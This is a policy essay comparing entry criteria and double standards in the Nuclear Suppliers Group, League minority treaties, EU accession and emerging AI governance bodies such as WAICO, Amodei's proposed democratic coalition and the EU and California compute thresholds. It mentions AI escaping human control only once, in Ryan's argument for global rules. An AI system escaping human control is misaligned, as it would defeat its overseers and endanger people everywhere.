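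In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group barred most nuclear sales to any non-nuclear-weapon state that did not open its entire nuclear complex to inspection. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* explains that this rule excluded India from almost all nuclear trade. India had nuclear weapons but counted as a non-nuclear-weapon state because it had not tested one before 1967, and it would not let inspectors into its weapons facilities.

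The United States wanted to resume that trade. According to Hibbs, the Bush administration saw a democratic and increasingly powerful India as a counterweight to China. After a three-year American campaign, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to an exception, set out in *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008). The document lifts the 1992 condition for exports to India that are for peaceful purposes and for civilian facilities under IAEA inspection. It names no other country and sets no conditions for another to obtain the same treatment.

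The exception notes that India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, put the civilian ones under inspection, and sign an Additional Protocol for them. India would also maintain export controls in line with the group's, refrain from transferring enrichment or reprocessing technology to states without it, and continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests. These commitments are real but much weaker than those of a non-nuclear party to the NPT, which has to accept inspections of all its nuclear material and give up nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association calls India's Additional Protocol largely symbolic because India's weapons production would continue outside inspection.

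The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) reported that almost half the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group proposed a total of about 50 amendments to the exemption for India at a meeting in August 2008. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led calls for trade to end automatically if India tested another weapon and for a ban on the most sensitive exports. India demanded a "clean" exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest but gave in after India repeated its promise not to test. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008) announced on 6 September that it had adopted the exemption by consensus. One diplomat told Reuters that "complete silence" followed the decision and that many members had felt pressured by the Americans.

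The consensus rule, which had let any member block the exemption, then began to work in India's favour. New Zealand declared that it expected the exemption to become "null and void" if India tested, and Japan and Ireland made similar statements. But the text contains no such provision. It only requires members to meet if one of them thinks circumstances call for it, and a single government can prevent the group from cutting off trade.

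India may have differed in a relevant way from Pakistan, which was also nuclear-armed and outside the treaty. In 2004 Pakistan confirmed that its leading nuclear procurement agent, Abdul Qadeer Khan, had shared uranium-enrichment technology with secret programmes in Iran, Libya and North Korea. India had no comparable scandal, although Hibbs says both countries spent decades trying to defeat the group's controls. A rule that rewarded a good export record would have served the group's purpose and could have applied to any country. The members named India instead, which left Pakistan with no standard to meet and made it difficult to tell how much the decision depended on India's record and how much on its value to Washington.

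Some of the group's members have also applied the rule loosely to their own exports. After 1992, Russia supplied fuel to an Indian power plant, arguing that refusing would raise safety risks. China has continued to export nuclear power plants to Pakistan, saying that it made the agreements before 1992. Many other members objected to these sales, but both countries remained in the group.

### India's application to join

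The waiver gave India access to nuclear trade, which is part of what entry usually brings, but no vote on the rules and so no standing in the sense used earlier. The 2008 decision asks the group's chair to consult India about changes to the group's guidelines. India can comment on the changes but can't block them.

India applied for full membership on 12 May 2016, according to its foreign ministry, as reported in The Hindu's *Early decision on India's entry remains in larger global interest* (2016). Pakistan applied around the same time. The group met in Seoul that June but reached no decision. World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016) reports that it agreed only to keep discussing the "technical, legal and political aspects" of admitting states outside the NPT.

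The dispute over India's admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group is partly about what the existing criteria mean. In 2001 the group adopted five factors for its members to consider when judging a candidate. One is compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but the guidance lists it as a factor "among others", so it isn't clearly a requirement. India argues that it can't be one. In July 2016 a minister told parliament that France, Argentina and Brazil had all joined the group before they signed the treaty, as NDTV reported. These precedents show that the group has admitted states outside the NPT, but they are less helpful on whether it should admit a state that intends to stay outside. All three countries later joined the treaty, France as a recognised nuclear power and the other two without nuclear weapons. India can't join as a recognised nuclear power and is unwilling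 to join without nuclear weapons.

India wants the Nuclear Suppliers Group to judge its application on its own merits. Pakistan, supported by China, wants criteria that would apply to every state outside the NPT. China's negotiator Wang Qun told Reuters in 2016, in an interview carried by ARY News, that international rules "will have to be respected, big or small". China also made clear that it would not approve India's application without opening the way for Pakistan's, because admitting only one state outside the treaty would be discriminatory.

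General criteria sound fairer and would give Pakistan something to work towards, but everyone drafting them knows who the candidates are. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat and former chair of the group who now heads the IAEA, worked with American officials on criteria that could in principle cover all future candidates, including Pakistan. One government objected on procedural grounds, and others suspected that the wording favoured India. China's support for general criteria is also self-interested, since they would help its ally Pakistan and delay its rival India.

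Deciding case by case lets members look closely at a country's export record, but it also makes it easier to favour a friendly country. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) argued that India's claims about energy supplies and climate targets had nothing to do with the purpose of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and noted that many members thought high politics should play only a minor part. The group had itself weakened that position in 2008, when it listed "the energy needs of India" among its reasons for granting India an exception.

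Admitting the two countries one at a time also poses a practical problem, because whichever joined first could veto the other. Members could require the first to give up its vote on the second's admission, but Hibbs points out that this would compromise the consensus rule on a decision of great importance.

India's application was still under consideration in July 2025, according to the Department of Atomic Energy's statement to parliament, *India's Application for Membership to the NSG* (2025). The government understood that no member explicitly opposed India, but that some had raised procedural objections "ostensibly" because India is outside the NPT. India had no plan to sign the treaty. According to Hibbs, however, a significant number of supplier states did not want to admit either country for the time being, including some that officially support India in principle.

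The Nuclear Suppliers Group has said little in public about India's membership. The *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), from South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation, does not mention India. Neither does the group's *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026), which reviews its work since 2022. In December 2025 India passed a law to open its nuclear sector to foreign companies, but *China's "Nuclear Veto" Remains India's Greatest NSG Obstacle*, in EurAsian Times, still identified China as the main barrier to membership. In June 2026, ten years after India applied, Slovakia promised a "constructive approach" to its membership, according to The Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

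### Minority protection for new states only

Founders can also require newcomers to do things the founders never had to do. Poland signed its minority treaty on 28 June 1919, the same day as the Treaty of Versailles. It had to guarantee equality before the law to all its citizens, allow minorities to use their own languages, and provide primary schooling in those languages where enough of the population spoke them. Members of the League of Nations Council could raise violations, and disputes could go to the Permanent Court of International Justice. Czechoslovakia, Romania, Yugoslavia and Greece accepted similar treaties.

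The French prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, defended the arrangement in a letter to the Polish leader Ignacy Paderewski. He argued that the powers had long set conditions for recognising new or enlarged states, as they had with Serbia, Montenegro and Romania in 1878. Romania's prime minister, Ion Brătianu, had already offered to accept any minority rules that all League members would accept for themselves. President Wilson replied that the great powers would have to guarantee the peace, and so were entitled to remove likely causes of war.

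The difference Wilson cited was relevant for some countries. Minorities made up about a third of Poland's population, and mistreating them could easily have started a war with a neighbour. But Italy signed no minority treaty, although it had just acquired more than 200,000 German speakers in South Tyrol. In the 1920s Mussolini's government closed their German-language schools. Italy had a permanent seat on the League's Council throughout, so it helped to supervise duties that it would have breached had they applied to it.

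In 1922 the League's Assembly expressed the hope that states without minority treaties would treat their minorities at least as well as the treaties required. This was not binding, and proposals for a general convention failed. On 13 September 1934 Poland's foreign minister, Józef Beck, told the Assembly that Poland would no longer cooperate with international supervision of its minorities until a general and uniform system existed.

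Beck's complaint about unequal duties was correct, but he also had other motives. The Soviet Union was about to join the League, where it could have taken up the treatment of Poland's Ukrainians and Belarusians. Poland had also faced petitions over its violent campaign against Ukrainian villages in 1930. Britain, France and Italy protested that Poland couldn't release itself from a treaty, but they did not offer to accept the same duties, and no general system followed. Poland now escaped supervision too, which made the arrangement more equal but did not help Poland's minorities.

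### The European Union's Copenhagen criteria

European Union leaders made a similar demand of the former communist countries that wanted to join when they met in Copenhagen in June 1993. A candidate needed stable institutions that guaranteed democracy, the rule of law, human rights and "respect for and protection of minorities". It also needed a working market economy that could withstand competition within the Union, and the ability to take on the obligations of membership.

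Some of the existing members had not accepted minority protection for themselves. When France joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1980, it declared that the article on minorities did not apply to it, because its constitution recognises no distinctions of origin, race or religion among citizens. Greece had still not joined the covenant in 1993. In 1997 the members wrote the political conditions for membership into the EU treaties but left out the protection of minorities. They added the rights of minorities to the EU's founding values only with the Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in 2009.

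The Council of Europe's Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities, opened for signature in 1995, allows a rough comparison between new and existing EU members. The European Commission often referred to the treaty when assessing candidates. When ten countries joined the EU on 1 May 2004, nine of them had ratified it, compared with ten of the fifteen existing members. France had not signed it, and Belgium, Greece, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had signed but not ratified it.

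The EU's treatment of ratification, which was never a formal condition of membership, shows a weakness of the tolerance gap. The EU kept all five incumbents that had not ratified, and it admitted Latvia, the one applicant that had not. The gap is therefore 5/5 − 1/1 = 0, which suggests equal treatment. But the candidates had spent a decade changing their laws under the Commission's supervision, and the incumbents had not. Latvia, for example, had made it easier for Russian speakers to become citizens. When applicants can improve before anyone decides on their case, the double standard shows up in how much they have to do rather than in how many the regime rejects.

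War was under way in Yugoslavia in 1993, and several candidates had large minorities and new, untested institutions. Those facts would support checking the candidates more closely against the same standard as everyone else, but they don't explain why France needed no standard.

The criteria also became much harder to enforce once a country had joined. The EU can suspend a member's voting rights for a serious and persistent breach of its values, but all the other governments must first agree that the breach exists. When the EU opened proceedings against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018, each promised to protect the other. Poland's case ended in 2024 without a suspension. Both former newcomers were by then established members and benefited from the same leniency.

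### What AI writers take from the nuclear case

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from the nuclear regime. For instance, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites it as a model for restricting access to the computing power used in training. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of those lessons are about fairness.

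In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed that an international body control the world's nuclear raw materials and all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They expect AI proposals that lock in one country's lead to look just as unfair to its rivals. In their view, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed because the superpowers could by then destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. That explains why the superpowers agreed, but it doesn't show that the terms were fair to other countries.

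Some writers try to copy the NPT's bargain as well as its restrictions. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would have participating states regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to states that stay out. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+", which would combine a limited spread of advanced AI with rules for its use and a share in the benefits. Hatz warns that approaches built on a club of technologically advanced states could deepen global inequality, a criticism also made of the nuclear regime. The record of Article VI suggests that if the restrictions have deadlines and inspectors but benefit-sharing does not, the excluded states may get only the restrictions.

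The analogy between AI and nuclear weapons fails in several ways that matter for admission. A nuclear explosion is a public event with a date, so the drafters of the NPT could easily tell which states to count as nuclear-weapon states. No single event marks when an AI developer becomes dangerous, and the technology changes so quickly that a list of leading developers could soon be out of date. The founders of an AI regime would therefore have to choose a threshold, and they could choose one that suits their own position.

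Peaceful and military uses are also harder to separate in AI. Article IV works, to the extent that it does, because inspectors can check whether a country is diverting nuclear material from its power stations. AI is a general-purpose technology, and the same model may be useful for both writing software and attacking computer networks. A state that gave up the most capable models in exchange for "peaceful" AI might lose much of the economic benefit.

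Inspection is also difficult because software is intangible and easy to copy. Some works in the review suggest tracking advanced chips instead, much as inspectors track uranium, because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. But chips aren't radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to find, and tracking them doesn't help control a trained model once somebody has released or stolen it.

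Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful despite these differences. Her central finding is that writers use nuclear history to borrow concepts, learn what to avoid and make ambitious proposals seem conceivable, rather than as a template. The lesson of the Baruch Plan, for example, depends only on how rivals react to a proposal that favours its author, so it applies even if chips and uranium are not similar. Still, as some of the reviewed works acknowledge, the nuclear regime is a single case, and nobody can know how a different treaty would have turned out.

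Private companies play a much larger part in AI than they did in the early nuclear programmes, which governments controlled from the start. The NPT could therefore give its privileges to five states without addressing companies separately. An AI treaty that exempted its founders would also have to specify whether the exemption covered every company in a founding state, including those formed after it signed.

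## Which states are admitted to AI governance bodies

States that set up an organisation to govern AI can restrict membership to countries that share their political values, or they can let any country join. The Global Partnership on AI, which a group of mostly advanced economies launched in 2020, takes the first approach, and the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) takes the second. A values test can exclude a state whose AI developers are safe. Open membership avoids that problem but doesn't guarantee new members much influence.

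### Entry rules and priorities

Guey and colleagues, who sorted fifteen AI instruments and institutions by their entry rules, also measured what each one prioritises. They rated how strongly its founding text emphasises seven families of principles, giving each family 0, 0.5 or 1. Five of those ratings make up an index of orientation:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

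Scores can range from −2 to 3. The European Union's AI Act gets −2 because it strongly emphasises rights and safety but none of the other three principles.

| Entry rule | Instruments and institutions, with orientation scores |
|---|---|
| Values test | Global Partnership on AI (−1), International Network of AI Safety Institutes (−1), G7 Hiroshima Process (−1.5), Council of Europe AI convention (−1.5) |
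| Capability | OECD AI Principles (−1) |
| Club | BRICS statement (2), Seoul Declaration (−0.5), Bletchley Declaration (−1) |
| Region | African Union strategy (1.5), ASEAN guide (0), EU AI Act (−2) |
| Open to all states | WAICO (2), China's Global AI Governance Initiative (1.5), UNESCO recommendation (1), UN dialogue and scientific panel (0) |

(The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich democracies. BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and ASEAN is the association of South-East Asian states.)

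All four bodies with a values test lean towards rights and safety, with an average score of −1.25. None of the four open bodies does, and their average is about 1.1. Guey and colleagues see two theories of what an AI institution is for. In one, like-minded states write rules among themselves and accept a smaller membership for the sake of cohesion. In the other, the founders build the widest possible coalition around access to AI and accept that its members will agree on less.

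However, the founders' identity predicts the scores better than the entry rule does. All eight bodies that Guey and colleagues class as Western or like-minded score below zero, including those that select by region, capability or invitation, while none of the other seven do. The BRICS statement, which comes from a club, ties with WAICO for the highest score. So the coding doesn't show that a values test makes an organisation care more about safety, or that dropping the test would make it care less.

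The way the index is scored may also explain part of the pattern. An organisation gains up to one point if its founding text promotes openness, and organisations that promote openness are presumably more likely to have open membership. Without that point, the two Chinese initiatives would still score above zero, but the UN dialogue and panel could fall to −1, the same score as the Global Partnership on AI.

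The coding has other limits. Four of the paper's five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and its main subject is a Chinese government project, although they declare no competing interests and have published their scores and data. They have not tested whether independent coders would give the same scores. The fifteen cases were drawn from more than a hundred institutions. Two of the four open ones are nearly the same body, since WAICO is meant to turn China's 2023 initiative into an organisation, and the other two average only 0.5.

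Guey and colleagues also wrote in June 2026, before WAICO had a treaty. They scored its aims from government announcements and gave it 1 out of 5 for formal structure, tying it with two declarations for the lowest score in the set. They also made three predictions that readers could check later. They predicted that WAICO's members would be mainly developing countries, that its founding arrangements would contain no political condition, and that its membership would overlap little with that of the Global Partnership on AI.

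### The states outside existing bodies

In its September 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI examined which countries had taken part in seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles, the Global Partnership on AI and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Seven countries had taken part in all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had taken part in none.

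Only G7 countries could have taken part in all seven initiatives, because one was a statement by G7 ministers. The figure of seven is therefore less informative than the figure of 118, which amounts to about three in five UN members. The 118 include all absent countries, whether or not they were refused admission. Some governments weren't invited, while others could have endorsed the OECD principles, which are open to non-members, but did not. These figures can't be used to calculate a tolerance gap, because they don't show who applied or who met the criteria.

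Still, a country that was absent when others wrote the rules had no say in them, whatever the reason for its absence. China has presented WAICO as an answer to this problem.

### The founding of WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in July 2025. Its 29 original members signed the founding agreement in July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres attending, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

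SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists 37 signatories to the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). It places 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Mchunu (2026) reports in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* that by November the Chinese foreign ministry counted all 38 signatories as founding members, including those that joined late.

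The predictions by Guey and colleagues have been correct so far. Most of WAICO's 37 signatories are developing countries, and many, such as Laos, Lesotho and Togo, had been absent from all seven initiatives in the UN count. None belongs to the OECD, and only three (Brazil, Senegal and Serbia) belong to the Global Partnership on AI. The signatories include several democracies, among them Brazil, Kenya and South Africa, as well as autocracies.

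However, countries may not be able to belong to both camps if the United States acts on the draft State Department letter described earlier. A state's other memberships would then become a criterion for admission, though they have no obvious bearing on how safely its developers build AI.

According to the law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), Article 10 of the WAICO agreement opens membership to all states, with no stated criteria or requirements, and WAICO's Council approves applications. This matches the prediction that there would be no political condition. A state can withdraw under Article 17 with at least a year's written notice, but it must still pay any contributions it owes.

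The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Mchunu reports that, according to a Chinese foreign ministry briefing, the Standing Committee of China's legislature had ratified it by 11 November 2026. The spokesperson said China was taking the lead, which suggests that the organisation still needed two ratifications to come into being.

### Equality inside an open organisation

WAICO has no entry criteria, but it can still turn a country away because its Council must approve each application. The agreement lists no grounds for refusal, so a rejected applicant would have no published standard to point to. Japan could at least show in 1899 that its legal codes were in force. Nothing suggests that WAICO has refused anyone, and its members clearly want it to grow. But a general invitation doesn't provide the threshold, visible to outsiders, that an even-handed rule needs.

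Limiting membership to states also excludes some important places. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China regards it as a province and since 2017 has kept it out of the World Health Assembly, where Taiwan used to be an observer. WAICO's Council can grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations, but China considers Taiwan to be neither.

WAICO's voting rules are fairly equal on paper. Under Article 7, the Council must first seek consensus. If that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, provided two-thirds of all members attend. With 29 members, 20 would have to attend, and 14 of those 20 could carry a decision. (Magliveras gives 13, which is just short of two-thirds.) No state has a veto or a permanent seat, so China could lose a vote. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, decides by consensus,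 which allows any member to block India's admission.

Magliveras worries more about the early stages. If only three states ratified, two could form a quorum and make decisions for all three. They could set the rules of procedure and the scale of contributions before most of the 38 signatories had a vote. The problem would disappear if the others ratified promptly, and the Council could revise its early decisions later. But states that join later usually need a majority to change the rules the first members agreed among themselves.

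Influence also depends on money, staff and technical expertise. China proposed the organisation, hosts its headquarters and has far more advanced AI developers than any other member. The agreement bases members' annual contributions on the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency, and takes into account each member's level of development and ability to pay. It also permits donations from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort the organisation's purposes. An AI company could therefore help fund a body whose functions include aligning technical standards.

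SESEC notes that most WAICO members have limited technological capabilities, and leaves open whether the organisation will produce "genuine pluralism or de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". One test will be who drafts its standards and whether members ever adopt one that China opposed. Equal votes matter less if only one member has the engineers to write a proposal. Guey and colleagues expect developing countries to use WAICO mainly to coordinate before negotiating elsewhere, in which case it may write few rules of its own.

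### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, proposed almost the opposite in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants democracies to form a coalition that builds AI according to their common values. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would adopt compatible safety rules, defend each other against hostile uses of AI, and spread its economic benefits within the coalition. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression.

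The coalition would start with "ideologically aligned democracies" and gradually admit other countries willing to meet its standards. Amodei hopes that the whole world will eventually join, and he would encourage this by steadily making membership more attractive and staying outside less attractive.

His argument for starting with democracies is mainly about security. He expects AI to become the dominant source of military and economic power, and thinks a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He also fears that autocrats could use AI to make repression permanent. If he is right about either, it is very important which governments control the most capable systems. His company would also benefit, because the chip restrictions he supports hold back its Chinese competitors. That interest is a reason to look closely at the criteria, though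 it doesn't refute his argument.

The self-application test is easy to run on this proposal because Amodei writes mostly about American law. He says coalition members "must have safeguards similar to those" he recommends for protecting civil liberties. He suggests four:

- rules that make fully autonomous weapons answer to courts, legislatures or senior officers instead of blindly following orders
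- a ban on using such weapons domestically
- an end to government bulk analysis of personal data bought from private companies
- a right for people facing adverse government action to use AI at least as capable as the government's

The United States did not have all four measures when Amodei wrote. He says current law lets agencies buy and analyse the data Americans share with companies. He presents the other three as measures to consider, while noting that the military already faces some limits on operating inside the country. The coalition would also coordinate mandatory testing of powerful models by outside experts, and governments could block the models' release. Amodei was still urging the United States to adopt that system too.

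Amodei isn't being hypocritical, because he wants the United States to change its laws and his requirement covers every member, founders included. But the order of events could still create a double standard. He expects aligned democracies to be "naturally amenable to joining", but describes later entrants as countries prepared to meet the standards. If the United States joined on a promise to close the data loophole while a later applicant had to close its own first, the coalition would repeat what the European Union did with minority protection. The essay doesn't set a deadline for founders or identify who would judge whether a country's safeguards were "similar" enough. A coalition could avoid the double standard by giving all members the same deadline and suspending any that missed it, although suspending the United States would probably end the coalition.

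### Ryan's objection and the case for a core

Jordan Ryan, a former UN official, replied to the essay within days in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026). He welcomes the call for binding regulation but objects to the international half of the plan. He argues that a pathogen designed with AI, or a system that escaped human control, would threaten people whatever their government's alliances. In his view, rules for such dangers need to be verified wherever the danger is and accepted as legitimate by those expected to comply, and a coalition of allies is poorly placed to achieve either.

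Ryan points out that developing countries appear in Amodei's international plan only as recipients of benefits. Many of them have weak cyber defences and health systems that could not cope with a sudden outbreak, so they have a lot to lose from bad rules. Ryan wants the most exposed states to have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. He also wants a UN General Assembly process on verification, and a body with broad legitimacy that could certify or restrict the most dangerous systems.

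Ryan is a little unfair to call the coalition a closed group, since Amodei wants it to expand. Outsiders could join but would have little say in the terms. Ryan is right that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty brought rivals into one system, but it did so on openly unequal terms.

The case for a like-minded core is reasonable and doesn't depend entirely on Amodei's military forecasts. A few governments that trust each other can usually agree on detailed rules faster than 190 can, and the group can then grow, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did. A group that states want to join can also change applicants' behaviour, as the European Union did when Latvia eased its citizenship rules before joining. Governments with independent courts and a free press may be easier to hold to their promises, because journalists, judges and opposition politicians can expose a breach.

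The UN has not offered a quick alternative. Magliveras, who does not support exclusive clubs, notes that the UN's current AI initiatives cannot produce binding rules and that nobody there is discussing a treaty. Ryan's process would therefore have to start almost from nothing.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating the coalition's different purposes as one. Whether a country is a democracy is relevant to preventing AI-powered repression, and arguably to sharing military technology. It has much less to do with whether a laboratory tests its models for help with bioweapons, which an autocracy might do carefully and a democracy might skip. Making access to safety methods depend on a country's values would therefore exclude countries for a reason unrelated to the purpose of sharing those methods, and could leave everyone less safe.

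The argument about courts and newspapers gives political systems some relevance even to safety rules, but only as a substitute for direct evidence. If inspectors can see how a developer tests its models, they have less need to infer this from its country's political system. Inspections may be hard to agree on, though. Ryan recalls that ten years of work on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001. The United States withdrew from the talks, so being a democracy doesn't guarantee that a government will accept inspectors.

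Democracies could instead keep defence cooperation and chip-sharing to themselves but open testing and incident reporting to anyone willing to follow the rules. Amodei might object that this removes an incentive to join. But using safety information as a reward would be odd if withholding it made a catastrophe more likely.

### China's position and China's conduct

China's government defends open membership as fairer to developing countries. At a State Council Information Office press conference on 17 June 2026, it described WAICO as a step towards multilateralism and a response to the global South's call to bridge the digital divide, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". WAICO's founding agreement commits its members to an "open,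 fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for developing AI.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes a related complaint about American restrictions on chips. It criticises export controls and "technological blockades" as signs of a zero-sum mindset that leaves less room for cooperation. This argument is close to the Chinese government's own, although the conference is a Beijing-based international organisation rather than part of the foreign ministry, and a Cambridge academic co-led the programme behind the report.

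China has a mixed record on these principles. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released powerful models that anyone can download, which fits the idea of a public good. But in December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and other electronics. It suspended the ban in November 2025. China can fairly say that it was retaliating, but it has more trouble reconciling the ban with its objection in principle to technological blockades.

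China also applies a values test at home. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". These rules don't directly contradict WAICO's, because they govern the content products may generate, while WAICO's govern which states may join. China's emphasis on sovereignty would also allow every country to regulate its own market as it likes. But a foreign developer might reasonably conclude that the "open" environment in the founding agreement doesn't extend to China's own market.

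The Chinese foreign ministry describes WAICO as following the purposes of the UN Charter, and SESEC lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles. Russia is a founding member of WAICO, although the UN General Assembly condemned its 2022 invasion of Ukraine as aggression in violation of the Charter. Admitting Russia did not break WAICO's rules, since respect for the Charter is not an entry criterion. But if the Council rejected another applicant for violating a state's sovereignty, it would be applying a double standard.

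China's export restrictions and chatbot censorship weaken its case for open membership less than they weaken its wider claims about open technology. A country with such policies can still be right that states should not need a particular political system to help write AI safety rules.

### Credit for belonging

Governments that wanted to avoid a values test could judge states on how well they govern AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries this way, using public information up to 31 August 2026 to place each in a tier on 22 indicators. The conference didn't publish overall scores and warned against reading the results as a ranking. No regime uses the results to decide admission, but they show how a criterion that looks neutral can favour countries that have already been admitted.

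One indicator measures participation in international mechanisms. To reach the top tier, a country must meet all six of these conditions:

- belong to a specialist international body on AI safety or governance
- have taken part in AI governance through a multilateral organisation such as the UN since 2024
- be a participating member of the international standards committee on AI
- have signed a joint international statement or similar document on AI
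- take part in joint international evaluations
- have hosted an international conference or summit on AI governance since 2024

Several of these indicators depend on other governments' decisions. A country can apply to join a specialist body, but the existing members decide whether to admit it. The indicator table cites the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as a source for both membership and joint evaluations, and Guey and colleagues classify that network as having a values test. A country that the network excluded on political grounds could therefore also lose marks for technical readiness. Joint evaluations count towards two other indicators, on safety research and on testing benchmarks, so one exclusion can affect several results.

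A largely Chinese group of experts has adopted a measure that partly depends on membership of a network China doesn't belong to, so deliberate favouritism towards China is unlikely. The experts more likely used memberships because they are easy to look up, while good safety practice is hard to observe from public documents.

Hosting a conference is a weaker sign of readiness still. A country needs money, a venue and enough diplomatic weight to attract guests, and none of those makes its AI developers safer. A country that participates in multilateral governance and the standards committee reaches the second tier if it also belongs to a specialist body, takes part in joint evaluations or hosts a conference. Hosting therefore earns as much credit as joint evaluations and can substitute for technical work. The World Internet Conference organises such events itself, so it may value them more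 highly than an outsider would.

The membership indicator has some relevance, because countries that share evaluation methods can compare their results, and a government that has never dealt with its counterparts abroad will probably struggle in an emergency. But membership can mean little in practice. In the assessment, more than half of the 24 countries had reasonably stable arrangements for taking part in international mechanisms, while fewer than 30% had them for exchanging information on risks across borders and holding joint exercises, which are much closer to what an AI safety regime would need its members to do.

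Incident reporting would make a better entry criterion. A government doesn't need an invitation to set up a reporting channel, require developers to use it and publish how it handled particular cases. Only about a quarter of the 24 assessed countries had stable arrangements of this kind, so most would fail, and 13 of them are high-income countries, the group most likely to be writing the rules.

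## Which companies are admitted, and who decides

The criteria for AI companies are separate from those for states. Legislators in the European Union and California impose heavier duties on some developers than on others, and an industry body chooses its own members. In June 2026, the US government also began deciding who could use certain American models.

| Gate | Who sets the criterion | What it measures | Who judges | Who is exempt |
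|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, stricter tier | EU legislators | Computation used in training, or capability | European Commission | Less capable models; until August 2027, models already on the market in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53, stricter tier | State legislature | Computation and annual revenue | State attorney general, through the courts | Developers with revenue of $500 million or less |
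| EU code of practice | Independent experts, with the Commission's approval | Commitments that a developer signs | The Commission's AI Office | Nobody, though signing is voluntary |
| Frontier Model Forum | The founding companies | Frontier models and commitment to safety | Member companies | Nobody, on paper |
| US review of frontier models | National Security Agency and other agencies | Hacking ability, on a classified test | Director of the National Security Agency | Developers that don't volunteer; reportedly, US models with downloadable weights |
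| US letter of 12 June 2026 | Commerce Department | Security risk of two named models | Commerce Department | Every developer except Anthropic |
| US chip rule of November 2026 | Treasury and National Security Council | The buyer's location and headquarters | Commerce Department | Qualifying US-headquartered companies |

### Size thresholds in Europe and California

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 give the largest developers the heaviest duties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, exempts the most heavily armed states from inspection.

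The stricter tier of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also put a model trained with fewer operations in the tier because of its capabilities. Developers in the tier must test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk.

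California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses two thresholds. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. All frontier developers must publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and only they face the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

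A company with revenue of $20 million that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations falls into the EU's stricter tier but outside the California law. If its next model takes 2 × 10^26 operations, California's lighter duties apply. The heavier duties apply only if the company's revenue passes $500 million, whether or not the model changes.

Computation is a relevant measure because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and developers can calculate it before release. But it is imperfect because better training methods produce the same capability with fewer operations. The Commission can correct for this by designating a particular model, whereas California's legislature would have to amend the law. A state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

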